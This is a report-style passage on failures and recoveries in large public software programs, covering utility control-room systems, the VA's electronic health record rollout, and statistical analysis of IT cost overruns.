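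Tropical Storm Isaias arrived on August 4, and by 5 p.m. about 514,000 customers had no power. LIPA's *Tropical Storm Isaias 30-Day Report* (2020) describes an overload that made itself worse. The software could not process outage reports as fast as they came in. When the automated phone service got no reply in time, it resent the same reports, which lengthened the queue. Repair estimates became inaccurate, so customers contacted the utility again, which made the queue longer still. At times the system stopped responding, and operators had trouble assigning crews.

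The estimates were poor even before the software slowed down. On an ordinary day PSEG assumed a repair would take two or four hours, depending on the type of fault. Before anyone had surveyed the storm damage, it multiplied both figures by 12 and gave customers estimates of 24 or 48 hours. Restoration took eight days. PSEG had started but not finished a setting that would tell customers it was still assessing the damage.

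Fixing the outage system would not have solved every problem. Too few lines connected two telephone companies' networks, and LIPA estimated that about 75 percent of calls to the outage number failed on the first day. The storm also damaged the grid in more than 20,000 places, so repairs would probably have taken days even with perfect software.

LIPA's *Isaias Task Force 90-Day Report Briefing* (2020) concludes that PSEG had upgraded the system without enough testing, knew before Isaias that it was not ready for a major storm, and did not tell LIPA. LIPA was not a neutral judge, since it was considering whether to end PSEG's contract, and the New York State Senate's *LIPA report details PSEG LI's failures in Isaias storm response* includes an acknowledgment that LIPA had also missed warning signs. But the state's utility regulator investigated separately and identified more than 70 potential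 violations of PSEG's emergency plan.

LIPA's chief executive thought the contract was part of the problem because it tied PSEG's pay to a short list of performance measures. Falcone (2020) points out in *Consideration of the Adoption of Recommendations from the Isaias Task Force Reports* that such a measure can record whether a company ran a stress test, but not whether the test was any good.

After the storm, PSEG went back to version 5.5, expecting it to be more stable, but by November both versions were failing stress tests. The FAA's centers could return to Host because it had carried the same traffic for years, whereas PSEG had no such evidence that version 5.5 could handle a storm like Isaias. Version 5.5 was also a poor choice to repair. LIPA's *Discussion of Isaias Task Force Quarterly Report* (2021) states that the vendor no longer supported it and that only two utilities still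 used it. PSEG nevertheless spent most of the first nine months trying to fix it.

LIPA's *Isaias Task Force Board report* (2021) records that version 6.7 was still failing performance tests in October 2021. PSEG put a repaired version into service in February 2022, 18 months after the storm. PSEG had added more powerful hardware, a filter for duplicate reports and a limit on how fast reports could reach the software.

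LIPA then ran its own checks, and its *Briefing on Outage Management System Independent Verification and Validation Final Report* (2023) covers 645 tests of individual functions. The system eventually passed 527, PSEG withdrew 107 as obsolete, and 11 could not run in the test environment. The pass rate is 82 percent of all the tests, or 98 percent of those PSEG did not withdraw. The higher figure is hard to trust because LIPA also found that PSEG managed its tests badly, though some of the withdrawn tests may well have been obsolete.

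The load tests were more worrying. On January 12, 2023, in a simulation of Isaias, the system stopped processing outage reports and testers could not recover it. It passed the same test six days later and two shorter tests in April. In June, in a simulation of a much more severe storm than Isaias, with 90 percent of customers out, the processing failed again, but this time a restart fixed it.

Nobody established the root cause. PSEG's changes make overload less likely but do not fix whatever makes the system fail when overloaded, and LIPA warned that another catastrophic failure was possible. By then the repairs had cost more than $47 million. Newsday reported that the failed system had cost $30.6 million.

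### Britain's abandoned replacement

Britain's grid operator matches supply to demand minute by minute, instructing power stations and batteries to raise or lower their output. National Grid, which ran the control room until 2024, planned to replace its software for issuing those instructions with the Electricity Balancing System (EBS). It abandoned the plan before EBS had fully replaced the old software.

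EBS stayed in use after the company gave up on it. A progress report from National Grid ESO, the part of the company that operated the grid, lists changes to the older balancing software that would reduce its reliance on EBS, so that the company could eventually switch EBS off. The older software had evidently come to depend on parts of the system meant to replace it, which left the control room with two systems to retire instead of one.

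National Grid wrote its plans and progress reports to describe its next steps, not to explain what had gone wrong or what it had cost. They are weak evidence of why EBS failed but much better evidence of how the company changed its approach.

In April and May 2022, National Grid ESO reviewed its balancing software with the energy industry and drew up a new plan, which led to the Open Balancing Platform. The company is introducing the platform one function at a time while the old software keeps running. The first part, which went live in December 2023, lets a controller send instructions to many small generators and batteries at once. The company planned to replace both existing dispatch systems by 2027, according to Energy Live News' *ESO replaces Balancing Mechanism with new platform*.

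By June 2025 the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that took over from National Grid ESO, was demonstrating tools for managing congested power lines on the new platform. NESO's *Balancing programme* also describes the plan for the year to March 2026, which included moving companies off the old data links that carry dispatch instructions. *End-scheme assessment of NESO's BP2 performance* (2025), by the energy regulator Ofgem, covers the operator's performance from 2023 to 2025, including the change from National Grid ESO.

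NESO reports that the volume of battery dispatch has increased five-fold since the launch. Companies also built many more batteries over the same period, so the increase is not all due to the software. Still, the launch gave controllers a function they use every day, which is more than EBS delivered as a replacement system.

The gradual approach has drawbacks too. Each new function has to exchange data with the old software, so the operator must build connections that it will later discard. Running several systems side by side also gives controllers more work, and some had been typing the same data into two of them. The riskiest step, switching off the old software, comes at the end.

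### Texas changes its market

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. Until 2010, it managed congestion by dividing its territory into a few zones. It then switched to nodal pricing, which sets separate prices at more than 4,000 points, or nodes. When the power lines into a city are full, more output from a distant wind farm can't reach the city, so a more expensive local plant has to run. Nodal prices then rise in the city and fall at the wind farm, even if both would have been in the same zone. This helps ERCOT choose the cheapest plants that can deliver power where it is needed.

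Texas's regulator ordered the move to a nodal market in 2003, but ERCOT missed the January 2009 deadline. In December 2008, *Texas Nodal Market Implementation* (Hinsley, 2008) rated the program's quality, schedule and budget all red. Hinsley, ERCOT's chief information officer, attributed the quality rating to the number of severe defects and the time it took to fix them.

The size of the overrun depends on the starting point. ERCOT's *Nodal Program Revised Preliminary Budget* (2009) compares the $351 million the regulator approved in May 2008 with a new figure of $660 million, an increase of 88 percent in eight months. Dyer (2010), a blogger critical of the program, puts the first estimates at under $100 million, which would make the new figure more than six times as high. ERCOT's board later set a ceiling of $658.7 million and a new start date of December 2010, according to North American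 Windpower's *Board Approves Nodal Budget*. By September 2010 the expected cost was about $640 million.

Fuquay (2008) reported that two influential legislators were so unhappy that the program looked at risk. Its survival depended on a new study of costs and benefits, which favored the program. In a news report carried by GENI, an energy nonprofit, the head of the state's regulator said the study seemed to confirm that nodal pricing was "the right thing to do for consumers".

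ERCOT also changed how it planned. The planners gave each task three estimates: the best case (B), the most likely case (M) and the worst case (W). The usual formula for combining them is:

expected time = (B + 4M + W) ÷ 6

If a task will probably take 10 weeks but could take 8 or 24, its expected time is 12 weeks. A schedule based on the most likely times would run late on average, because tasks can overrun by much more than they can finish early. According to ERCOT (2009), the planners also mapped about 190 dependencies between projects and chose a schedule they had a 75 percent chance of meeting. GAO has criticized the FAA for lacking both an allowance for uncertainty and a combined schedule.

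Utilicast (2008), an outside reviewer, had advised ERCOT to stop enhancing the old zonal software unless the business critically needed a change. This would keep the requirements for the new system from constantly changing, which had been one of the troubles with AAS. Utilicast also wanted a close look at the risk that power companies would not accept the tests for going live.

ERCOT ran market trials with those companies and operated the full system for 168 hours as a reliability test. It judged the companies ready based on their training and their performance in the trials (ERCOT, 2010). The new market opened on December 1, 2010, the date ERCOT had set almost two years earlier. Energy Risk's *Smooth start for Texas nodal* describes an orderly transition.

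Spending continued after go-live. ERCOT (2010) proposed to set aside another $25.2 million for the following year, including $11.9 million for recurring annual charges. A smooth start is also little evidence of whether the market was worth its price, but it does show that a program rated red for quality, schedule and budget can recover if its owner accepts a long delay and uses the time to test.

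### How often control rooms lose their software

FirstEnergy's failure was extreme, but utilities often lose part of their energy management systems. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* cites 521 such events between October 2013 and April 2019, or nearly eight a month. Utilities reported them voluntarily, so the true number is probably higher.

In a smaller set of 74 events, NERC's *Industry Advisory* found that complete outages lasted 57 minutes on average and partial outages 39 minutes. One complete outage of average length would therefore exceed a year's allowed downtime at the 99.99 percent run-time that ReliabilityFirst cites.

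Software failure was a recurring theme in those 74 events. But NERC applies that label whenever software fails or freezes, and describes it as "an occurrence rather than a true cause". It covers both a race condition that went undetected for years and a fault introduced by the previous night's update. We therefore can't use it to work out what share of outages comes from software changes, which is the number that would matter most for modernization and for AI tools that need frequent updates.

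The main findings of NERC's latest annual review, published in June 2026, are that the North American grid performed reliably in 2025 but that the margin for error is shrinking (American Public Power Association, 2026). Those findings concern the grid as a whole, and a control room can lose its software without any customer losing power, as long as nothing else goes wrong before the software comes back.

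### Abrupt and gradual switchovers

The grid cases only partly support the view that gradual switchovers work and abrupt ones fail. Britain abandoned a wholesale replacement and made progress once it moved in small steps, while Long Island upgraded a whole system just before storm season and had problems as a result. But Texas changed its entire market on a single day, and probably had little choice, since buyers and sellers need to agree on one set of prices. FirstEnergy's alarms failed without any switchover.

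Realistic practice fits the four cases better. ERCOT and the power companies rehearsed together before anyone depended on the new market. Britain's controllers practice in live use, one function at a time, with the old software still available. The first real peak for PSEG's system came during the storm, and the company had not shown that its fallback could cope either. For an AI tool, the equivalent would be running it alongside the existing software through some difficult days before operators rely on it.

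Luck may explain some of the difference. Isaias arrived two months after PSEG's upgrade, whereas the reports of a smooth start in Texas describe a new market that had not yet been through a crisis. The British platform has not yet replaced everything it is meant to replace.

Four cases are also far too few to estimate how often either method succeeds. Even if Long Island and Texas were a random sample of abrupt switchovers, which they are not, one success in two attempts would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 99 percent for the true success rate.

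The evidence on how particular systems failed is much stronger. GE's engineers reproduced the alarm crash in a laboratory, and LIPA's testers saw the outage system stall again more than two years after the storm.

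## Inquiries into electronic health record programs

New records software changes the daily work of almost everyone in a hospital, so these programs depend on the cooperation of far more people than a control-room upgrade does. England tried to buy such software for the whole country at once. In the US, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) harmed patients in its fourth attempt to replace its records software. It stopped for three years, then installed the new system at 13 sites in 2026. Researchers can now compare pessimistic forecasts with early results from the restart.

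### England buys for everyone

In 2002 the British government launched the National Programme for IT to give every patient in England an electronic record that staff across the National Health Service (NHS) could use. The Department of Health split England into five regions, chose one main supplier of hospital records software for each, and negotiated the contracts centrally and quickly. The hospitals did not sign these contracts, and most had little say over which product they would get.

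Buying centrally let the department bargain on behalf of a whole country and pay suppliers only when they delivered working systems. But doctors and nurses had little say in what the software should do. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticized the department for failing to win clinicians' support. Two of the four regional suppliers, Accenture and Fujitsu, left before finishing their work.

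The program did deliver a national broadband network, a secure email service and digital X-ray systems in hospitals across England. Unlike these, detailed patient records required hospitals to agree on how to run a ward, and most hospitals never received the planned software. In May 2011 the National Audit Office concluded that the £2.7 billion spent on those records so far was not value for money. The committee was just as critical that summer, and in September the government announced that it would dismantle the program and let hospitals make more of their own choices.

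### VA's fourth attempt

VA treats more than 9 million veterans, and most of its hospitals still use VistA, the health record system it built itself. *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026) lists the three efforts that VA abandoned: HealtheVet, a plan to rebuild VistA; iEHR, a new system shared with the military; and VistA Evolution, an upgrade of VistA.

In June 2017 VA chose instead to buy the commercial product that the Defense Department was already installing, so that a single record could follow a person from military service into VA care. The supplier was Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022 and which is called Oracle here. VA planned a rollout of about ten years and began in Spokane, Washington, on October 24, 2020.

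The Defense Department, which uses the same software as VA with different settings, began its rollout at four sites in 2017 and finished in March 2024. This shows that the product could be deployed at every hospital in a large organization. VA's troubles must therefore have come at least partly from how VA and Oracle set the software up, tested it and connected it to VistA.

### Orders that went nowhere

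Suppose a doctor in Spokane wanted a patient to come back for a follow-up visit. The doctor filled in an order and picked a clinic from a drop-down list. Oracle was supposed to match each type of order to the places that could receive it, a step called mapping, but the list also included places that Oracle had not matched to that order. If the doctor picked one of those, the software showed the order as complete but sent it to a holding list called the unknown queue. The clinic never received the order, and the software did not warn the doctor.

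The VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022) reconstructs how staff discovered that radiology orders had been lost. Patients began asking about scans that nobody had scheduled, and four days after go-live a radiology technician reported the problem. The next day Oracle's help desk found more than 2,000 lost orders. They dated from the switchover, when staff had retyped radiology orders from VistA into the new system.

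Orders kept collecting in the queue, and by June 2021 the system had failed to deliver 11,043 of them, including 8,531 radiology orders. Hospital staff could not see the queue, so an Oracle employee sent them a daily list, and they cancelled and re-entered each order. As with FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003, the people relying on the software could not tell the failure from normal operation.

VA's clinicians carried out 1,286 assessments of what had happened to patients and identified 149 harm events.

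| Level of harm | Events | VA's definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 2 | Permanent loss of function or disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care | A homeless patient at risk of suicide got no follow-up appointment, later called a crisis line with a razor in hand, and went into psychiatric hospital |
| Moderate | 52 | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care | A patient with swollen legs never got compression stockings and needed urgent care |
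| Minor | 95 | No injury, longer stay or higher level of care | A patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment with a pharmacist |

Nearly two-thirds of the events involved no injury by VA's definition. That definition may understate the harm, since 14 months of uncontrolled diabetes can cause health problems that appear years later. VA OIG did not independently verify the department's data.

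Oracle's other customers knew about the queue and had discussed it on a user forum since at least 2014. One Oracle manager told investigators that all of the company's clients have the queue and "monitor and work through" it. Nobody at the Spokane hospital was monitoring it because nobody there knew it existed. After seeing a draft of the report, Oracle produced a document saying that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020. That leader and the leader's supervisor both said they had not known about the queue before go-live, and VA could not find the email cited in the document.

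VA's deputy secretary disputed much of the report. He blamed most unfilled orders on human error and argued that the radiology orders should not be counted because they had not gone unfilled. He also asked for a comparison with the number of unfilled orders in VistA, the old system. This was reasonable, since some orders go unfilled in every hospital and nobody had a baseline for the 149 events. But VA OIG had a good answer for this particular fault. VistA warns a doctor about an invalid order and does not let the doctor sign it, a safeguard that the new system had removed.

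Oracle took until September 2021 to remove the unmatched locations from the list, and until February 2022 to add a warning for doctors. In June 2022 the program's director told investigators that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average, but investigators had checked the queue that morning and found 522 orders.

Hospital leaders in the region did not want Oracle to remove the queue, which makes sense because staff can at least recover an order from a list. A better safeguard would be for the receiving clinic's system to confirm each order and for someone to follow up when no confirmation arrives. An AI assistant that places orders or books appointments would need the same safeguard, because its own record of completing a task would not prove that the clinic had received the request, just as the doctor's screen in Spokane did not.

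### Unsent letters in Norway

Central Norway had a similar failure with software from a different American company, Epic. The region's program, Helseplattformen, aims to give hospitals, family doctors and municipal services such as nursing homes a shared record. St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim, the largest in the region, switched over in November 2022. Early the next year it discovered that thousands of letters, including some to patients and family doctors, had never gone out.

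Doctors protested and called for a halt, but the region still installed the system at its other hospitals. Messages evidently also get lost in other vendors' systems and outside VA. Both products had worked in many American hospitals before these launches, but that did not guarantee that the settings at a new site would route every message to the right place.

### Medication data that changed on the way

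While VA replaces VistA one hospital at a time, the old and new systems have to share data. A veteran may get a prescription in Columbus, Ohio, which has switched, and later visit a hospital that has not. Clinicians at the second hospital need to know what the veteran is already taking.

VA gives every drug a unique number. When a doctor prescribes a drug in the new system, the system sends that number to a shared database. Hospitals that still use VistA retrieve the number from the database, and VistA uses it in its usual check for drug interactions.

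An error in Oracle's code sent the wrong identification number for a drug whenever VA's mail-order pharmacy processed the prescription. That pharmacy handles about 80 percent of outpatient prescriptions. If a blood thinner was sent with the number for an antacid, for instance, a doctor could prescribe a second drug that causes bleeding and get no warning.

The fault dated from October 2020, and staff at a VistA hospital discovered it on March 31, 2023, about 29 months later. Oracle corrected the code within a week, but the fix applied only to new prescriptions. According to VA OIG's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), VA first asked Oracle to resend the old data and then withdrew the request. Because VA prescriptions last no more than a year, VA decided to let the wrong entries expire by April 2024.

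Investigating this error led staff to others, including missing, duplicate and incorrect records of drugs and allergies. VA could not work out which patients those errors affected, so it treated everyone with a prescription or an allergy recorded in the new system as at risk:

190,000 with a prescription + 126,000 with an allergy − 68,000 counted twice = 248,000

The widely reported figure of 250,000 patients counts people whose records might have been wrong. About 120,000 patients were known to have wrong data, and roughly 67,000 of them had received care and prescriptions at VistA hospitals. VA did not know whether the errors had harmed any of them, and as of December 2023 a senior VA health official knew of no comprehensive plan to find out. VA had drafted a message to patients that August, but officials in Columbus did not act on it because they could not tell whether it was final.

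Oracle had tested the connection before go-live, but its plan focused on whether data got from the new system to the shared database. It did not include checking whether the data was still accurate when a doctor at a VistA hospital used it. GAO had urged VA in 2021 to fix all critical and high-severity test findings before going further. VA had none outstanding at any of the next five go-lives, but those findings could not reveal problems in a step that nobody had tested.

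Until the data was corrected, VA told doctors and pharmacists at VistA hospitals to check for dangerous combinations by hand whenever a patient had also used a hospital with the new system. VA OIG doubted that busy staff could keep this up, because the instructions were long and staff had to remember to use them for a small share of their patients.

The new system had also made work harder for pharmacists in Columbus. The hospital hired nine more, a 62 percent increase, and its managers wrote up about 29 workarounds for tasks that the software handled badly. Some of this was predictable. VA's deputy inspector general told Congress that VA leaders knew in 2021 that users were still having problems but went ahead at four more medical centers (Case, 2024). The managers in Columbus did prepare for a year, and they quickly brought a backlog of prescriptions under control.

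The inspector general published the pharmacy findings in March 2024 alongside two reports on scheduling. Together, the reports linked the new system to patient harm and one death, according to Nextgov's *Issues with VA's new EHR have contributed to patient harms* (2024). These individual cases do not show how the system affected overall death rates.

### The pause

The system was also unreliable. The inspector general counted 360 outages, severe slowdowns and functional faults at the first five sites, as Briefly's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026) notes. He attributed the weak controls over such incidents mainly to how VA wrote its May 2018 contract.

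VA delayed further rollouts of the system in October 2022 and halted them in April 2023. It made one exception, a hospital in North Chicago that it runs jointly with the military, which switched to the system in March 2024. VA used the pause to change the system's settings and had made more than 1,500 changes by June 2024, but about 1,800 change requests were still waiting in February 2025.

Staff liked the system better than they had in 2022, but the improvement was too small. In a VA survey from September 2024, 1,247 of 1,670 users, or 75 percent, disagreed that the system made them as efficient as possible. That is a demanding standard, and many people might say the software they use at work doesn't meet it either. Asking staff at VistA hospitals the same question would have made the result easier to interpret.

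Faults in VA's Oracle Health record system continued into 2025. A joint investigation by The Spokesman-Review and The Washington Post found that an emergency patch on July 1 had caused the system to freeze, and that in late August the system failed for at least two days to record information about upcoming appointments. Staff also described disappearing notes, wrong doses and living patients marked as dead, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *VA staff cite Oracle Health EHR glitches as expansion nears*. Oracle executive Seema Verma responded that the company was proud to be helping VA finish the project. VA blamed mismanagement by the previous administration.

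In December 2025, just over 100 days before the restart, Oracle and VA officials told a House hearing that they had made significant progress, Healthcare Dive reported, but lawmakers were still worried.

### The restart as a test

The restart could test a prediction in *Challenges in Deploying the Oracle Cerner* (2025), a critical paper hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper blamed VA's troubles on inadequate testing, training, documentation and user support. It predicted that unless VA fixed these problems, continuing the rollout would bring more risk to patients, more work for staff and higher costs, "without significant value to Veterans".

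VA restarted the rollout in April 2026 with four hospitals in Michigan, and by the fall it had switched all 13 sites planned for the year. That took six months, while the first six sites had taken almost three and a half years, including the pauses. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, published on November 18, notes that VA relied on standard processes and workflows to go faster. VA officials said that the Michigan hospitals were generally meeting their performance targets, and took this as a sign that the hospitals could serve veterans about as well as before. VA based this conclusion on its own data and had not finished surveying the staff.

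The Veterans of Foreign Wars had criticized the earlier go-lives, but in *Beyond Go-Live*, its September testimony to Congress, it credited VA with listening to complaints and improving. Praise from a former critic is better evidence than praise from VA Secretary Doug Collins, who said that the last two sites, Anchorage and Cleveland, "had no problems at all". Will (2026) reports in *Here's how Congress, stakeholders are preparing for Oracle execs to testify* that Collins's deputy, Paul Lawrence, called people with concerns about the Cleveland rollout "luddites".

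*VA physicians' and dentists' association urges pause in new health record system* (Graham, 2026) reports that the association wanted independent safety reviews, and repairs at hospitals already using the software, before VA switched more hospitals to it. *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a former Oracle employee's allegation that the company laid her off for warning supervisors that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could endanger veterans. She has a grievance against the company, but she could see problems that outsiders could not. Reviewers could check her claims against training records and fault reports, which is one reason for the independent reviews the association wants.

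The early results are evidence against the most pessimistic view, that VA could not install this software at scale without a repeat of Spokane. They are much weaker evidence that the system has no hidden faults. Staff in Spokane noticed lost orders within four days, but the wrong drug numbers went undetected for 29 months. By November 2026, the Michigan hospitals had used the system for about seven months, and Anchorage and Cleveland for only weeks.

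The connection between the old and new systems, where the medication fault arose, will also be in use for years. VA has switched 19 of about 170 sites and plans 26 more in 2027. That would leave about 125 for 2028 through 2031, or about 31 a year. Until the last site switches, veterans will keep moving between hospitals with different systems.

VA has been acting on GAO's advice, though late. *Most GAO recommendations for VA EHR program remain unfulfilled*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that VA had fully carried out two of 18 recommendations as of December 2025. VA had completed four by August 2026 and seven by November, leaving 11 open after all of that year's sites had gone live. Like the FAA, VA still had no complete schedule combining all the work. Its good results suggest that 13 sites were manageable without one, but 26 in a year will be harder.

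Collins attributes part of the improvement to making about 90 percent of the software the same at every hospital. In England, imposing one product on many hospitals was among the main complaints. The order of events may explain the difference. VA standardized after staff at the first sites had used the system for years and requested thousands of changes, whereas England chose its products before most of the people who would use them had any say. VA also changed the software, its training and its management over the same period, so nobody can tell how much standardization helped.

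### The cost

The pessimists have a stronger case on cost. In 2022 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, estimated that the program would cost $49.8 billion, with $32.7 billion for 13 years of installation and $17.1 billion for 15 years of running the system afterwards. GAO repeatedly asked VA to update this figure to account for the pause.

In September 2025 VA told members of Congress that the rollout would cost $37.2 billion through 2031, which is 14 percent more than the institute's $32.7 billion if both figures cover the same work. *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that VA later estimated the cost at $56.5 billion, but that auditors were still waiting in November 2026 for the records behind that estimate. The estimate may prove right, but Congress has had to approve money for the program without a total that anyone outside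 VA can verify.

The larger dispute is over Oracle's share of the cost. In 2026 VA raised the ceiling on Oracle's contract from $10 billion to $27 billion, which surprised many in Congress. VA replied that it had disclosed the total cost a year earlier, but Democratic staff on one of the oversight committees said it had never explained what the total included or that Oracle would get nearly $27 billion of it. The House committee subpoenaed Oracle's chief executive, Mike Sicilia, who testified in November that a wider scope of work justified the increase (Hughes, 2026, *Lawmakers press Oracle CEO on ballooning VA EHR modernization costs*). The ceiling limits what VA may order but does not commit it to spending the full amount.

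By March 2025, VA had committed about $13.84 billion to its electronic health record program, and less than half of that, $5.85 billion, was for the software contract with Oracle. Most of the rest was for computers and networks, program management, and the part of VA that runs the hospitals. A hospital that budgets for an AI tool by looking only at the license fee could similarly underestimate the total cost.

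## Statistics on cost and delay across many projects

Statistics on thousands of software projects suggest that failures as bad as the Advanced Automation System are unusual, because the typical project finishes on budget. But a minority overrun so badly that they account for all of the average overrun. A planner who knows only the typical result or only the average will misjudge the risk.

### Forecasting from past projects

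Reference class forecasting predicts how a project will turn out from the results of a "reference class" of comparable past projects. It draws on work from the 1970s by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued for basing estimates on what happened to similar plans (the "outside view") rather than on the details of the plan itself (the "inside view"). ERCOT's planners in Texas took an inside view. They gave each task a best, likely and worst case, which allowed for uncertainty, but every number was still a guess about their own project.

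*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) explains how to use past projects to forecast a new one. The planner chooses a set of similar projects, works out how far each one overran, and compares the new project with that distribution. If a funder will accept a 20 percent chance of going over budget, the planner adds enough money to have covered the overruns on 80 percent of the past projects. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) puts that addition at 273 percent of the first estimate for the Olympic Games, whereas organizers typically add 10 to 15 percent.

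The method assumes that the new project will do no better or worse than the old ones. Planners can adjust the forecast, but the Hong Kong guide recommends this only on strong evidence, since an adjustment can reintroduce the original optimism. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) explains that British Treasury and transport guidance requires planners to add allowances for optimism, which come from forecasts of this kind.

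### Thousands of software projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has led much of the research on software overruns. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) compared budgets with actual costs for 1,471 projects. Public agencies ran 92 percent of them, and 83 percent were in the United States. On average, the projects cost $167 million and ran 27 percent over budget. One in six went over budget by an average of 200 percent and took almost 70 percent longer than planned.

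A later, larger study, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half were US federal projects, whose records the researchers obtained through freedom of information requests. The rest came from companies that agreed to share their data. For the 4,677 projects with usable cost figures, the actual cost averaged 1.8 times the estimate, but the median was 1.0.

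The average overrun varies widely between studies, from 27 percent in one from 2011 to 80 percent in one from 2022. McKinsey's *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value*, which also drew on Oxford research, puts it at 45 percent for projects with budgets above $15 million. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) gives 73 percent for 5,360 IT projects.

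These samples differ, and a few extreme cases can also change an average substantially. One project in the 2022 data, a small job to customize a workflow, had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 280 times as much. It alone adds six percentage points to the average overrun of all 4,677 projects.

The worst cases account for the whole average. Flyvbjerg's book with Dan Gardner, which strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* quotes, reports that 18 percent of IT projects ran more than 50 percent over budget, and that those projects averaged 447 percent over. Their contribution to the average for all projects is therefore:

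18% × 447% ≈ 80%

That is more than the overall average of 73 percent. If both figures describe the same set of projects, the other 82 percent must have finished about 9 percent under budget on average.

Projects that keep to their budgets can still be late. In *Overspend?* (2013), a study of public-sector software, the typical project had no cost overrun but took 24 percent longer than expected.

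Costs are easier to forecast for other kinds of infrastructure. In the 2026 data, 50 electricity transmission projects ran 8 percent over budget on average, and only 4 percent of them went more than 50 percent over. A utility can apparently predict the cost of a new power line much better than the cost of the software that monitors it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute this to modularity, because builders of power lines use the same basic parts repeatedly. But they picked the four project types with the lowest average overruns, classified them as modular, and then tested whether modular projects had lower overruns, so their test is partly circular.

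### Why the average misleads

The 2022 paper found that the worst overruns follow a power law:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

Here X is a project's actual cost divided by its estimate, m is the smallest X the formula covers, and a determines how quickly extreme cases become rare. The best fit had a = 1.3 and m = 2, so it covers projects that cost more than twice their estimates. (The paper prints 2.3 instead of 1.3 because the exponent in its form of the equation is one higher.) The chance that a project in this group costs more than four times its estimate is (2/4)^1.3, or 41 percent. For ten times, it is (2/10)^1.3, or 12 percent. A manager whose project has already doubled in cost therefore has little reason to assume that the cost won't rise much further.

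A small value of a also makes the average unreliable. Suppose we sort these projects into bands that cost 2 to 4 times their estimates, 4 to 8 times, 8 to 16 times, and so on. From each band to the next, the cost ratios double and the number of projects is divided by 2^a, so each band contributes 2/2^a times as much to the average as the one before it.

If a is more than 1, each band contributes less than the one before, and the average is finite. If a is exactly 1, every band contributes the same amount, and if a is less than 1, each band contributes more than the last. The bands never end, so the average is infinite in both cases. The variance, which measures how widely results are spread, depends on the squares of the ratios. Doubling a ratio quadruples its square, so each band contributes 4/2^a times as much to the variance as the one before, and the variance is infinite whenever a is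 2 or less.

An infinite mean signifies that the sample average never settles as more projects are added, because new extremes keep pulling it upward, even though every real project has a finite cost. At a = 1.3 the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the average does eventually settle, but often too slowly to help a planner. Delays are less extreme. For the 962 projects with schedule data, a is 2.3, so the average delay is a better guide than the average cost overrun.

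The value of a is uncertain. In the 2022 paper, it is 2.2 if the formula covers every overrun, 1.3 if it starts at twice the estimate, and below 1 for some starting points between about 7 and 19 times the estimate. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) covered 23 kinds of project and found that only IT had a value of a of 1 or less.

The estimated average overrun also depends on the formula used. Past Olympic Games cost 2.72 times their estimates on average, but *Regression to the Tail* (2020) fitted two fat-tailed curves to the same data, and these implied true averages of 3.59 and 8.46. Planners are safer using the observed share of projects that passed each level of overrun, which doesn't depend on a formula.

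### A $10.2 billion program

The table below uses the second phase of the FAA's rebuild, expected to cost about $10.2 billion, as an example. The first two rows use the frequencies for 5,403 IT projects in *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024*. The third uses the 2022 data, in which 495 of 4,677 projects more than doubled in cost. The last two use the power law to extrapolate from the third.

| Outcome | Share of past IT projects | Final cost of a $10.2 billion program |
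|---|---|---|
| On or under budget | 59% | $10.2 billion or less |
| More than 50% over | 18% | Above $15.3 billion |
| More than 2 times the estimate | 11% | Above $20.4 billion |
| More than 4 times | 4% | Above $40.8 billion |
| More than 10 times | 1% | Above $102 billion |

On these figures, a budget of $10.2 billion would probably be enough, but Congress would have to set aside $15.3 billion to bring the risk of an overrun below one in five. If the program were among the worst 18 percent and overran by that group's average of 447 percent, it would cost about $56 billion.

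The bottom rows deserve much less trust than the top ones. The researchers found no significant difference between the tails of smaller and larger projects in the 2022 data, but the largest estimate was $593.5 million, about a seventeenth of the FAA's figure, and half were below $0.7 million. A $1,500 job can grow 280-fold before anyone senior notices, whereas Congress would almost certainly stop an air traffic control program long before it reached $102 billion.

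The table is also too optimistic because Flyvbjerg's team measures overruns from the estimate at the final decision to invest. Overruns are larger when measured from an earlier estimate, and the FAA's $10.2 billion is probably closer to an early one, since the second phase still has no dates.

The FAA could use a narrower reference class of its own earlier programs. ERAM's budget rose by about 16 percent. The forecast for the Advanced Automation System was 77 percent above its 1988 figure by the time the FAA cut the program back. These programs are much more similar to the new one than a workflow job is, but there are only two.

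### What the overrun figures leave out

An overrun depends on the first estimate as well as the final cost, so a manager can avoid one by asking for too much money at the start. Most of the pressure, though, is probably to estimate too low. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) distinguishes between planners who are too optimistic and planners who deliberately understate costs to win approval. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* cites evidence that the International Olympic Committee pressed Tokyo's organizers to publish budgets below what experts forecast. The budgets in the 2022 data also came out of negotiations within each organization.

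The choice of starting point can change the result completely, as it did for the Texas nodal program. The work also changes. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* points out that a project with a large overrun is almost never exactly the project that planners first costed.

A project that comes in under budget is not always a success. *Overspend?* identifies a group of "starved" projects that spent 75 percent less than planned, presumably because someone cut their funding.

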